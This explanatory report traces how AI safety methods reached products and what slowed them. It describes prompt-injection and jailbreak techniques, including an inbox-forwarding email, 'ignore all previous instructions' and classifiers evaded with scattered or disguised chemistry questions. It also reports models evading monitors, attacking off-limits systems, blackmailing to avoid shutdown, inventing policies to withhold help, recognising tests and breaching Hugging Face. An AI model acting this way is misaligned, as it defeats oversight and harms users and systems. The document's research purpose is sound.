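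Some valuable uses of watermarks, such as estimating how many news articles carry one, don't involve accusing anyone. Suppose a detector finds 80% of marked texts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. If it flags 4% of 100,000 news articles, about (4 − 1)/(80 − 1), or 3.8%, carry the watermark. A researcher can't be sure about any single article, but the estimate for the whole collection is fairly good if the error rates hold for news.

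The case for keeping the detectors private is harder to judge. A public detector would let anyone trying to remove a watermark check whether they had succeeded, and many users would treat a flag as proof. But a watermark that only approved organisations can check is little help to readers who want to know where a text came from.

A reasonable compromise might be a public tool that accepts only long passages and has a false positive rate of perhaps 1 in 30,000. If textGrain's signal keeps growing with length as it did between 200 and 400 tokens, the tool would find most unedited watermarked passages of 800 tokens, and nearly all its flags would be correct even if only 10 texts in 1,000 were watermarked. It would miss most short or heavily edited texts, and it would need to warn users that a person may have written the first draft of a flagged text.

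## Why did some training methods reach products within months?

OpenAI held back its text watermark for about three years. During that time it published another safety technique, the instruction hierarchy, and used it in a product three months later. Two other techniques reached products at least as quickly. All three change how a developer trains a model but not the software that serves it.

| Method | Paper | First production use | Lag |
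|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI (Anthropic) | December 2022 | Claude, by 14 March 2023 | at most 3 months |
| Instruction hierarchy (OpenAI) | April 2024 | GPT-4o mini, 18 July 2024 | 3 months |
| Deliberative alignment (OpenAI) | 20 December 2024 | probably o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | about minus 3 months |

These cases show that training methods can reach products within months, so long lags are not a general rule. But this section includes them because they were fast, so they are weak evidence of how often methods move that quickly.

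### Constitutional AI: principles in place of human labels

In ordinary RLHF, people decide which of two answers is less harmful. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, handed that job to a language model and gave it 16 written principles. Their method has five steps:

1. A model trained only to be helpful answers a prompt meant to draw out something harmful, such as a request to hack a neighbour's wifi.
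2. The model criticises its answer in light of a randomly chosen principle and rewrites it. It does this four times for each prompt.
3. The team trains another model on the original prompts and the rewritten answers, leaving out the criticism.
4. That model writes two new answers to each harmful prompt, and a judge model estimates which one fits a random principle better.
5. The team trains a reward model on these judgements and then proceeds exactly as in RLHF.

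The fifth step uses the judge's confidence to set the label. If the judge gives answer A a probability of 0.42 and answer B 0.18, the label is 0.42/(0.42 + 0.18), or 0.7. This number replaces μ in the RLHF loss, which is then lowest when the reward model scores A higher than B by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. A label of 1 would push the two scores apart without limit. Bai and colleagues got much better results with the graded labels. When they let the judge reason in writing first, its probabilities were nearly always close to 0 or 1, so they restricted its labels to between 40% and 60%. Without that restriction, the trained model gave more extreme answers.

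The team used 182,831 harmful prompts, 42,496 of them written by people. It used no human labels for harmlessness, but it did use 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. Raters found the resulting model significantly less harmful than models trained on human labels alone. The model also explained its objections, whereas Anthropic's earlier assistant had often avoided sensitive questions.

The comparison somewhat favoured the new method because Bai and colleagues told these raters to prefer an explanation to a dodge if both were harmless, while the older model had learned from labels that tended to reward dodging. Models overtrained with the new method could also scold users, or add "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most answers to harmful prompts.

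Anthropic's *Introducing Claude* (2023) announced the assistant's public release on 14 March, after some months of closed trials with companies including Notion and Quora. ETCentric's *Anthropic Shares Details of Constitutional AI Used on Claude* confirms that Anthropic used the principles to help train it. Since the trials may have begun before the paper came out, the lag from paper to product could be close to zero.

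### The instruction hierarchy: ranking instructions by source

A chatbot receives instructions from the company that built the application, from the user, and sometimes from a web page or document it reads. Without special training, it may treat them all alike. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks an email assistant to read the latest message. The message tells the assistant to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, and it does.

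OpenAI researchers trained a model to give priority to the application builder's instructions (the system message), then to the user's, and last to text from tools such as a web browser. The model should still follow a lower-ranked instruction that is consistent with the higher-ranked ones. For example, a car-sales bot should switch to Spanish if a customer asks, but it should not agree to sell a car for $1.

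They made two kinds of training example. For compatible instructions, they split a request such as "write a 20-line poem in Spanish" into pieces, placed the pieces at different ranks and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. For conflicting instructions, they trained it to minimise

loss = −ln π(*y*₀ | *c* + *m*),

where *c* is the conversation without the attack, *m* is the attack and *y*₀ is a good answer to *c* alone. The model sees the attack but learns to answer as though it were absent. If nothing legitimate is left to answer, it learns to refuse. For web pages, a second model learned by reinforcement learning to write instructions that fooled the first.

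Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo with the method and compared it with a copy that had similar training but none of these examples. Resistance to attacks improved by up to 63%, and by up to 34% on kinds of attack that they had deliberately left out of training. The trained model did worse on two tests made up of harmless requests designed to look suspicious. The researchers warned that it was probably still vulnerable to powerful attacks.

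On 18 July 2024, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o mini was the first model to use the method (Willison, 2024, *18th July 2024*). When a journalist asked OpenAI's Olivier Godement whether this should stop users from telling a bot to ignore all previous instructions, he replied, "That's exactly it" (BTW Media, *GPT-4o mini tackles the ignore all previous instructions trick*).

### Deliberative alignment: teaching the policy itself

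In Constitutional AI, the principles shape the training labels, but the final model never learns their text. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a way to teach a model the wording of a safety policy and how to apply it. The method is for reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer.

1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, with no safety examples.
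2. It adds the relevant policy text to a range of risky prompts and has the model reason and answer. A reward model that can read the policy filters the results.
3. It deletes the policy text from the prompts and trains the model on what remains. The reasoning now cites rules that the prompt no longer contains, so the model has to learn them.
4. It continues with reinforcement learning, using the reward model from the second step.

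In OpenAI's example, a user asks o1, in a simple letter code, how to take payments that the police can't trace. The model decodes the request in its chain of thought, identifies the rule against helping people break the law, and refuses.

OpenAI (2024) reported in o1's system card of 5 December that the model avoided unsafe answers 92% of the time on the company's harder set of forbidden requests, compared with 71.3% for GPT-4o. The newer model also answered slightly more of the harmless questions that sound dangerous, 94% against 92.4%. The two models differ in many other ways, so deliberative alignment may not account for all of the improvement.

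The same card describes an unusual side effect. A monitor checked about 100,000 answers to artificial prompts for signs of deception. In 91 of them, it reported that the model had invented a policy and withheld information to comply with it. In one case, the model refused to help with a study plan for a Chinese university because it had decided that helping would be cheating.

OpenAI shipped deliberative alignment before publishing it. OpenAI named the method on its web page for the o1 system card (2024), two weeks before announcing it on 20 December. In the earlier o1-preview system card, dated 12 September, OpenAI (2024) wrote that its models could reason about safety policies. The time from publication to product is negative because of OpenAI's publication schedule, and outsiders don't know how long the research took.

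### Conditions for fast adoption

The three methods produce training examples in much the same way. A model writes a better answer under favourable conditions, and the developer then trains it to give that answer without them. To create those conditions, Constitutional AI adds a round of criticism, the instruction hierarchy removes the attack, and deliberative alignment puts the policy text in the prompt. The developer can generate such examples automatically and use them in its existing fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Astral Codex Ten's *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec* calls deliberative alignment a straightforward extension of existing technology.

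Constitutional AI and the instruction hierarchy add nothing to the cost of an answer after training. Deliberative alignment makes the chain of thought somewhat longer, but a reasoning model writes one anyway. Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, which share only the idea of written rules with Constitutional AI, increased computing costs by nearly a quarter.

The inventors also worked for the companies that shipped the models, which helped because they already had access to the models, training software and internal policies. Outsiders who wanted to copy deliberative alignment lacked this access. *STAR-1* (2025), a project to make open reasoning models safer, had to write its own policies for eight categories of harm because earlier studies had not supplied any.

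Finally, each method improved the product in ways customers notice. Businesses want a bot that follows their instructions, and users dislike evasive answers and needless refusals. A watermark gives chatbot users no comparable benefit. Constitutional AI also let Anthropic change a model's behaviour by rewriting a principle, without collecting new labels.

Because all three cases met all of these conditions, they can't show which one mattered most.

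### Hidden instructions after the launch

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, ran the first outside test of the instruction hierarchy within four days. He tried common attacks on GPT-4o mini and found that the new training made little difference. He concluded that "system instructions are still not a security boundary" (quoted in Willison, 2024, *22nd July 2024*).

Later models did better, but the improvement varied between tests. In one of OpenAI's tests, the model has instructions in its system message to act as a maths tutor and not give away the answer, and the user tries to trick it into doing so. GPT-4o passed 33% of the time and o1 passed 95%. In simpler conflicts between system and user messages, the pass rate rose only from 68% to 78%.

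In March 2026 OpenAI was still working on the basic skill. Its paper *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) identifies three difficulties: a model may understand the ranking but fail because the instructions are too complicated, the model that grades the answers makes mistakes, and training can reward a model for refusing everything. OpenAI responded by training on very simple tasks that a short program can grade, such as answering only "yes" or "no" while a user argues for something else. GPT-5 Mini's pass rate in conflicts between system and user rose from 84% to 95%, but its win rate against o1 in ordinary chat fell from 71% to 66%, so this time the safety gain came with some loss of quality.

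Models have had more trouble resisting malicious instructions hidden in web pages and documents than those given directly by the user. GPT-5.6 Sol failed against about 0.05% of direct attacks but 3.77% of hidden ones, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports rates of 0.01% and 0.21% for the newer model. One plausible reason for the gap is that an agent often has to act on what it reads, such as the steps on a booking page. The 2024 method avoided this problem by treating every instruction on a web page as hostile.

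An attacker who can try repeatedly does much better. The following results come from OpenAI, two articles by The Decoder (*Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*) and VentureBeat:

| Model | Test | Success rate for the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, strong attacks | 4.7% after 1 attempt, 33.6% after 10, 63% after 100 |
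| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no added safeguards | 17.8% after 1 attempt, 78.6% by the 200th |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan | 2.0% after 15 attempts |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan | 27.0% after 15 attempts |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan | 8.5% after 15 attempts |

The tests may differ in their attacks and safeguards, so the most reliable comparisons are between models from one company tested together. If each attempt on Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7% chance of success, an attacker would succeed at least once in 100 attempts 99% of the time. The actual figure was 63%, which suggests that the model resists attacks well in some situations and is quite easy to fool in others. A customer who doesn't know which kind of situation they are in can learn little from an average failure rate.

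Anthropic's best result is for Opus 5, which no attack defeated in 129 browser scenarios. By the rule of three, attacks could still succeed in up to about 2.3% of similar scenarios. Opus 4.6's results are a reason for caution about such zeros, because it resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but most attackers succeeded against it in a graphical interface. According to The Decoder, OpenAI had acknowledged that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

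Much of the recent progress comes from other techniques. OpenAI credits Astra's gains to adversarial training against GPT-Red, an automated attacker. Wallace and colleagues had left this kind of work for the future. Anthropic reports that improved safeguards around Opus 4.5 cut the success rate of browser attacks from 8.0% to 1.4%. Both approaches take more work than the original method because they require searching for attacks or running extra checks.

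Independent researchers still consider the problem unsolved. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) calls the boundary between trusted and untrusted instructions brittle, and *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) says prompt injection has been documented almost everywhere companies deploy language models. The developers' percentages come from prepared attacks, so they don't measure how often real users suffer a breach.

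### Written principles in unfamiliar situations

Constitutional AI and deliberative alignment face a broader test, which is whether a model applies its principles when the situation is new.

OpenAI now trains its models on many worked examples of its Model Spec, a public document about how they should behave. For GPT-6 Astra, it built some tests only after training had finished, so the model could not have trained on them. Other tests used situations that training had not targeted.

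| Behaviour in the test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round a safety monitor that had blocked a command | 5% | 0% |
| Worked around a warning or an access barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked off-limits systems when its assigned task was too hard | 55.4% | 0% |
| Caused an unintended outcome in workplace tasks, with a written policy on when to ask first | 8.0% | 3.0% |

These are large improvements, and the first two rows are good evidence that the training carries over to new situations. But Astra ignored the intent of a warning in about one run in five. In the workplace tasks, the policy required the user's approval for some actions, such as purchases, but the model still made unauthorised transactions in 4.3% of the relevant tests. OpenAI designed the tasks to be difficult and ran the warning test without its usual safeguards, so the rates in ordinary use should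 be lower.

OpenAI cautions that a test without failures doesn't establish reliability elsewhere, partly because models can recognise tests. GPT-6 Astra was also less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, which makes it harder to check whether a model is applying a policy. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that some of the better behaviour could be a warning sign. This is hard to rule out because a model that had learned to produce what its grader rewards would also do well on the tests. The improvement also didn't carry over reliably to GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved.

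Anthropic's results are also mixed. The company reports that Opus 5 scored particularly high on following Claude's constitution, its current statement of principles. Sonnet 5 followed the constitution better than Sonnet 4.6 had, but its overall alignment fell short of larger models. These scores come from Anthropic's own tests of its own principles. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026), an outside study of open models, attributes unsafe behaviour in models trained this way to their base models.

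### Did early release bring dependable use closer?

Releasing the instruction hierarchy in a product probably helped OpenAI improve it. Outsiders found its weaknesses within days, and OpenAI had a commercial reason to keep working on them. Two years later, direct attacks almost never succeeded in OpenAI's own tests. Nobody knows how long this would have taken without the release.

Even so, most of the difficult work came after release. The 2024 experiment needed only a modest set of examples and ordinary fine-tuning, but resisting a persistent attacker has taken automated red teaming, extra safeguards and several generations of models. Customers used the product throughout, and those who took Godement's assurance literally relied on a protection that didn't yet work.

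Dependable use is "not shown" for all three methods because no developer has published error rates on real traffic for any of them and kept those rates within a stated bound as its models changed. Counting from each method's paper, the lag is at least three years and eleven months for Constitutional AI, two years and seven months for the instruction hierarchy, and one year and eleven months for deliberative alignment.

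## Which obstacles recur, and could they have been seen at the demonstration?

Constitutional AI reached a product within three months of its demonstration and activation probes about nine years after theirs, but nobody has shown dependable use of either. The table compares all the cases.

| Technique | Demonstration | First production use | Lag to production | Dependable use | Lag to dependable use | Obstacle that took longest |
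|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | June 2017 | by January 2022 (InstructGPT), November 2022 (strict definition) | at most 4 years 7 months, 5 years 5 months | not shown | at least 9½ years | a measure that stands in for the goal |
| Adversarial training | December 2014 | no clear date | unknown | shown to fall short | at least 11½ years | opponents who adapt |
| Misuse classifiers | January 2025 | May 2025 | 4 months | not shown | at least 22 months | opponents who adapt |
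| Activation probes | October 2016 | by January 2026 | at most 9 years 3 months | not shown | at least 10 years 2 months | inputs that differ from the test set |
| Sparse autoencoders | October 2023 | none, only release audits | at least 3 years 2 months | not shown | at least 3 years 2 months | a measure that stands in for the goal |
| Text watermarks | January 2023 | by October 2024 (Gemini), October 2026 (OpenAI) | at most 21 months, 3 years 8 months | not shown | at least 3 years 10 months | a developer who loses by deploying |
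| Constitutional AI | December 2022 | by March 2023 | at most 3 months | not shown | at least 3 years 11 months | inputs that differ from the test set |
| Instruction hierarchy | April 2024 | July 2024 | 3 months | not shown | at least 2 years 7 months | opponents who adapt |
| Deliberative alignment | December 2024 | probably September 2024 | about minus 3 months | not shown | at least 1 year 11 months | inputs that differ from the test set |

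RLHF has two production dates because OpenAI later listed the first InstructGPT models as trained without reinforcement learning. The entries in the last column are judgements, since most techniques met several obstacles. The column leaves out delays from not yet having a system to use the technique on, such as a good language model for RLHF or a popular chatbot for probes. Those delays explain much of the long lags for these two techniques.

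False alarms, running costs and lost business can keep a safeguard out of a product. Adaptive attackers, unfamiliar inputs and misleading measures usually don't stop a company from launching the safeguard, but they matter more afterwards, when people want to rely on it.

### Inputs that differ from the test set

Distribution shift affected nearly every technique. Probes missed short requests inside long prompts, watermark detectors missed edited text, and adversarially trained networks failed under kinds of change they had not been trained on.

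Anyone building a misuse probe in 2025 could have tested it on long prompts, although Alain and Bengio could not have tested their 2016 probes on chatbot traffic. The simplest test is to surround each of five known attacks with harmless code and run the probe again. In tests by Kramár and colleagues, the probe that averaged over all tokens missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of long ones. Five padded attacks would almost certainly have exposed this problem, because the probe would miss all five only about once in 20,000 tries if length made no difference.

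An ordinary test can also miss differences between models. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained the same systems repeatedly, changing only details that should not matter, such as the random numbers that set the starting weights. The copies scored about the same on ordinary test data but behaved differently on harder tests. This happened in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records.

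The problem is called underspecification because the training data and the test score don't determine which of many equally good solutions the training will find. A mismatch between the training data and the real world would not fully explain the problem, because it should make all the copies of the model fail in the same way.

D'Amour and colleagues used three kinds of stress test to find such differences: scoring each subgroup of the data separately, drawing all the test data from a different source, and changing one thing in an input to see whether the answer changes when it shouldn't. McKenzie and colleagues used the third kind when they removed the word "emergency" from a harmless question and found that their probe stopped flagging it.

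Their examples predate modern chatbots, but the Gemini probes show a similar pattern. Kramár and colleagues trained each design from 100 random starts and kept the copy that did best on the validation data. Another copy was often much better on the test data, which differed from the validation data. Choosing the copy with the best validation score instead of a middling one lowered the weighted error by only 0.8 percentage points on average. Replacing the simple averaging probe with the best design lowered it by 3.9 points.

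Retraining a probe from ten random starts takes little compute, so a first paper can easily include it. When a method trains a whole language model, each extra start requires training the model again, and few researchers could afford ten runs.

### Opponents who adapt

Adaptive attackers are a problem for adversarial training, misuse classifiers, probes and the instruction hierarchy, and anyone who rewrites a marked text can defeat a watermark.

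Running the attack from the 2014 adversarial training paper in several small steps instead of one would probably have exposed the method's main weakness. The easiest way to test the instruction hierarchy was to give an outsider a few days with it, which was all Johann Rehberger needed to find weaknesses after the launch.

Developers can foresee an attack and still fail to stop it. Sharma and colleagues expected people to ask for coded answers, and they trained the classifier that reads questions to block such requests. Cunningham and colleagues describe two kinds of attack that testers still got through. Some testers scattered the pieces of a forbidden question through a computer program and told the model to reassemble them. Others had the model replace the names of chemicals with harmless words, such as the names of food flavourings, so that the answer looked innocent to a classifier that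 had not seen the question.

Getting round a safeguard can also make the model's answers worse. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two attacks of this general kind to difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. A paper that reports only how often attacks get through omits this benefit of the safeguard. But the gap between the two figures suggests that a patient attacker could find a method that harms the answers less.

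### Error rates that are small per use but large in total

An error rate that looks low in an experiment can be too high for a product that people use millions of times a day. This obstacle affected misuse classifiers, probes and watermark detectors. Information Age's *Anthropic's Claude to watermark AI-generated text* reports that OpenAI withdrew an AI-text detector in 2023 because of its "low rate of accuracy". That detector did not use a watermark.

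The first check, multiplying the error rate by the expected number of uses, needs no experiment. Measuring the false alarm rate requires ordinary messages, which researchers outside the big companies can get. Cunningham and colleagues set their first two designs to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. On Anthropic's own traffic, the designs refused 0.073% and 0.038%. The refusal rate on the public data was higher, but by less than a factor of three. That is accurate enough to reject a classifier like Anthropic's first prototype, which refused 44% of traffic.

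Testing for missed dangerous requests takes more work. Such requests are so rare in ordinary conversations that a public collection may contain hardly any, so researchers have to write their own.

### Running cost and delay

Adversarial training, the first misuse classifiers, and training probes on long prompts all needed a lot of extra computation. Researchers can measure this from the start by running a few thousand messages with and without the safeguard and comparing computation and response times.

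Sharma and colleagues set low computing costs, quick replies and few false alarms as conditions of success. Their first paper reported the extra computing and refusals, so Anthropic knew what it needed to improve.

A test of how much a technique slows a service should imitate heavy use. The probe for Reflection AI's Beam needed so few arithmetic operations that it seemed likely to add almost no delay, but it noticeably slowed the service when many users shared the chips.

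### A measure that stands in for the real goal

Developers can train only against something they can measure, and that measure can improve while what they care about does not. This can happen with RLHF, which raises a reward model's score; with sparse autoencoders, which reduce the error in reconstructing activations; and with adversarial training, which uses a fixed limit on how much an image may change.

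The papers that first demonstrated these techniques often contained signs of the recurring obstacles. Christiano and colleagues' system learned to keep a Pong rally going without scoring, and Bricken and colleagues wrote that they had no satisfactory way to measure how good a dictionary was.

For RLHF, an inexpensive test is to train well past the usual stopping point and have people compare 100 answers from the later version with 100 from the earlier one. This estimates how often people prefer the later version, to within about ten percentage points. If the reward model's score has risen but people choose the later answers only a third of the time, the score is no longer a good guide to what people prefer.

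Researchers can test a sparse autoencoder by creating artificial activations from known features and counting how many it recovers. A 2026 study did this, but the test needs no real model, so researchers could have run it much earlier.

Safety tests are also proxies for real use, and a developer can check with little effort whether a model recognises them, as Williams and colleagues did. This matters most for deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about rules and could also help it reason about whether it is being tested.

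### A protected model that is replaced every few months

In 2015 Sculley, Holt and colleagues drew on their experience as Google engineers to warn, in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, that machine learning systems are fairly quick and cheap to build but expensive to maintain. They summed up one cause as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". A trained system combines all its inputs, so a change to one can alter how it should use the others.

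They were especially wary of systems that take their input from another model. The second system adjusts to the first model's quirks, so even an improvement to the first model can cause new errors in the second. Probes carry this risk because they read the activations of a model that the developer will soon replace.

Classifiers that read text depend less on the protected model. Cunningham and colleagues used their designs to guard Claude Sonnet 3.7, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released within about seven months. They thought the switch from Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 made little difference to their comparison of the first two designs. Watermarks also transfer fairly easily, since the key affects word choice whichever model supplies the probabilities. RLHF doesn't transfer this way, because each new model needs its own training, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra soon after releasing GPT-6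 Astra.

The easiest early test is to build the same safeguard for two successive versions of an open-weight model and compare the error rates. Some of the work has to be repeated for every new model, because the old error rates may not hold for it.

Sculley and colleagues also observed that a mature system may contain at most 5% machine-learning code, and that "results found at small scale rarely reflect the reality at full scale". These were observations rather than measurements, but later cases fit them. In Anthropic's bug bounty, for example, testers saw an apparent jailbreak because the code around the classifier let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had correctly raised an alarm.

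### No one with the duty or the means to act

A detector prevents harm only if its alarms reach someone with the responsibility and power to respond. Most readers and teachers cannot use OpenAI's or Anthropic's text watermark detectors. In April 2025, no rule required OpenAI to act on its testers' doubts about GPT-4o. One developer had no plans to fix jailbreaks that FAR.AI reported.

*'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) quotes the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning as saying that in many cases AI companies had not deployed internal safeguards.

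Researchers can't test a company's procedures in a paper, but they can write down who would receive an alarm, how soon, and what that person is allowed to do, and they can estimate the workload. On a service with a million exchanges a day, the probe in Anthropic's final design would pass on about 55,000. Checking those by hand, at five minutes each, would take about 570 full-time reviewers, so a second classifier has to do it. The 500 or so exchanges that the system finally refuses would take about five reviewers.

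### A developer who loses by deploying

OpenAI feared that a watermark would drive users to rivals. Misuse classifiers for cyberattacks carry a similar risk because they may block paying programmers. Constitutional AI and the instruction hierarchy did not have this problem because they made the product better for customers.

A survey is a cheap way to test for this obstacle. OpenAI found it in April 2023 by surveying ChatGPT users, three months after the green-list paper. The university researchers behind the paper could have run a survey too, though they would have had to find the users themselves. A trial with a small share of users gives better evidence, but only the developer can run one.

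### Little published research on systems in use

Most of these tests require few resources, but few researchers study safeguards in deployed products. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 generative AI papers that five leading companies and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. They classed 1,178 as safety and reliability research.

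Only 4% of the companies' generative AI papers dealt with high-risk uses or effects, such as medical advice, finance, misinformation and persuasion, compared with 6% of the universities' papers. Strauss and colleagues found only four papers on moderation and filtering, the field that includes misuse classifiers. They estimated that only about 15–35% of the papers on testing and evaluation dealt substantively with systems already in use.

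These figures probably understate what companies know. Strauss and colleagues identified high-risk topics by searching titles and abstracts for keywords, and they left out system cards, where developers now report many of their safety tests. The period they studied also ended two months before Anthropic put its classifiers into production. But outsiders can't use unpublished knowledge to judge whether a safeguard works. University researchers are freer to publish but rarely see the data.

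### Outside testers are short of time and access

Independent testers could fill part of the gap, but in July 2026 some said their work was getting harder. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, some had only days to examine a model before release, down from weeks. They often shared one connection to the model and quickly reached its usage limit.

Suppose the limit is 1,000 queries a day. In three weeks a tester can run 21,000, and if none fails, the rule of three puts the failure rate below about 0.014%. In three days the tester can run only 3,000, so the lowest possible bound is 0.1%, seven times as high. A short test also gives adaptive attackers less time to learn from failed attacks, which they depend on.

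Some tests have also become expensive. A company asked to build a harder cybersecurity benchmark told Axios that it would need to buy details of unpublished software flaws, which can cost $50,000 to $100,000 each. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said that models increasingly cheat and learn to recognise tests. He also said that companies give testers access voluntarily, so testers have to stay on good terms with them.

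Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version come too late for some risks, so more time just before release would not address them. For example, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was still testing them. Apollo wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees, so that they can also check whether monitoring covers every internal use and how staff respond to warnings. Apollo has an interest in this idea because it is trying to become such an evaluator, but the timing of the breach supports its argument.

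Access is improving somewhat. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside evaluators, although people still questioned the science and the evaluators' independence. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but wrote that the pilot programme did not provide the employee-level access that chief executive Sam Altman had pledged in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also described the pilot as much more restrictive than Altman had promised.

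### Predicted obstacles that mattered less

It is easy to list obstacles after they have caused trouble. A fair check on hindsight has to include the warnings that came to little, and there were several:

- **Human labels for RLHF.** In 2017 the cost of human judgement looked like a major barrier, and Christiano and colleagues worked hard to reduce it. Five years later, about 40 contractors were enough for InstructGPT.
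- **Deeper models.** Bricken and colleagues warned that their results from a one-layer model might not carry over. Within eight months, sparse autoencoders were finding meaningful features in Claude 3 Sonnet.
- **Worse writing from watermarks.** Google's live trial found no significant change in users' ratings. Anthropic notes that people who compared marked and unmarked answers side by side saw no difference in quality either.
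- **The cost of classifiers.** Cunningham and colleagues wrote that the computing cost and refusals of the first design had limited its viability as a product. Anthropic launched its classifiers anyway, eight months before it published the cheaper design, though the cost may have discouraged rivals.

Some warnings were right. For RLHF, sparse autoencoders, the instruction hierarchy and misuse classifiers, the original researchers recognised the obstacle that later took longest.

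Researchers could therefore see many of the obstacles early, but they could not easily tell which would matter most. Nearly every technique will seem to face several of the eight obstacles, so listing them doesn't solve that problem. The tests are more useful because a technique can pass them. Google's trial gave good reason to stop worrying that its watermark would make Gemini's answers worse, and five padded prompts would have been enough to reject the averaging probe.

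## Is it true that only engineering remains?

A popular view is that engineering will remove these recurring obstacles. Anthropic came close to saying so about interpretability in 2023, and several researchers have made similar claims about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend.

### Three claims in one phrase

Someone who says that only engineering remains may mean any of these:

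- Nobody needs a new idea.
- Known kinds of work will solve the problem if people do enough of them.
- People can put the work on a schedule.

Each claim can be true while the next is false. OpenAI had a text watermark ready in 2023 and needed no new idea to release it, but more work would not have led to its release, because the company still had to decide whether it wanted one.

Aviation shows why work that is sure to succeed may still be hard to schedule. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (Barak, 2025) puts the fatal accident rate in commercial aviation at about one in 16 million flights. Deaths per kilometre travelled took 50 years to fall about a hundredfold. Even someone certain at the start that careful testing and redesign would achieve this could not have known how long it would take.

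People also set schedules for work that does need new ideas, as OpenAI did in July 2023.

### OpenAI's four-year aim

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team that would have four years to try to solve the core technical problems of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It said that this would take scientific breakthroughs and that RLHF would not be enough, because RLHF depends on people being able to judge what a model does.

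In AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), one of the team's two leaders discussed its plan to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person and have it do the rest. To check that system, the team would use other AI systems to help people judge difficult work and search automatically for bad behaviour. It would also deliberately train some misaligned models to see whether its tests detected them.

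OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over the four years. Its standard for success included evidence that would convince other researchers that the problem was solved.

The team lasted about ten months. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reported that OpenAI disbanded it in May 2024, after both leaders resigned, and reassigned the remaining 25 or so people. Half a dozen anonymous sources told Kahn that the team never got close to the promised computing power and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests for more. One of them said nobody had settled whether the promise meant equal shares each year or most of the total in the fourth year. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who ran the company, replied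 that it had to keep improving its safety work to match the stakes, and they emphasized testing models under development.

The four years end in July 2027. The team's collapse shows that a research schedule depends on the company's willingness to keep funding it. It doesn't show that the technical goal was out of reach, because the team never had the resources the plan called for.

### Solvable, according to Leike, but not solved

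Leike now leads alignment science at Anthropic and has become more optimistic. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he reports that simple measures worked surprisingly well on 2025 models. In tests, earlier models often blackmailed people to avoid being shut down. Anthropic added some example answers, reinforcement learning prompts and synthetic data for the reward model, and from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards the rate of such behaviour was essentially zero.

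Leike also narrowed the goal, arguing that people do not have to align a superintelligence themselves if they can build a model that matches them at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves to do it well. They should be able to check such a model because the research is in their own field. By January 2026, Claude was writing almost all of the team's research code.

This is close to saying that known kinds of work will be enough, at least up to that point. But Leike calls present-day alignment "easy mode" because people can still read and understand what models produce. His team spent much of 2025 on hard tasks without clear right answers and made little progress, and did not fully understand why. He also warns that even when people know how to solve a problem, they still have to do the work.

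A reader commenting on Leike's essay also pointed out that human research groups make different mistakes and correct one another, while many copies of one model may all make the same mistake. Fixing the blackmail problem did not prevent other kinds of misbehaviour, such as the reckless actions Claude Mythos 5 later took.

### Learning from failures

Adrià Garriga-Alonso goes further than Leike. In *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, he argues that models are already starting to do what their users intend, though he says he is not fully convinced. He left an AI safety job in December 2025 because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*.

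His main argument is that developers can fail many times and learn from each failure, as engineers do when a bridge collapses. New models are expensive, improve fairly slowly during training, and have so far been only somewhat better than the previous ones. He therefore doubts that any one model could suddenly gain a decisive advantage over everyone else.

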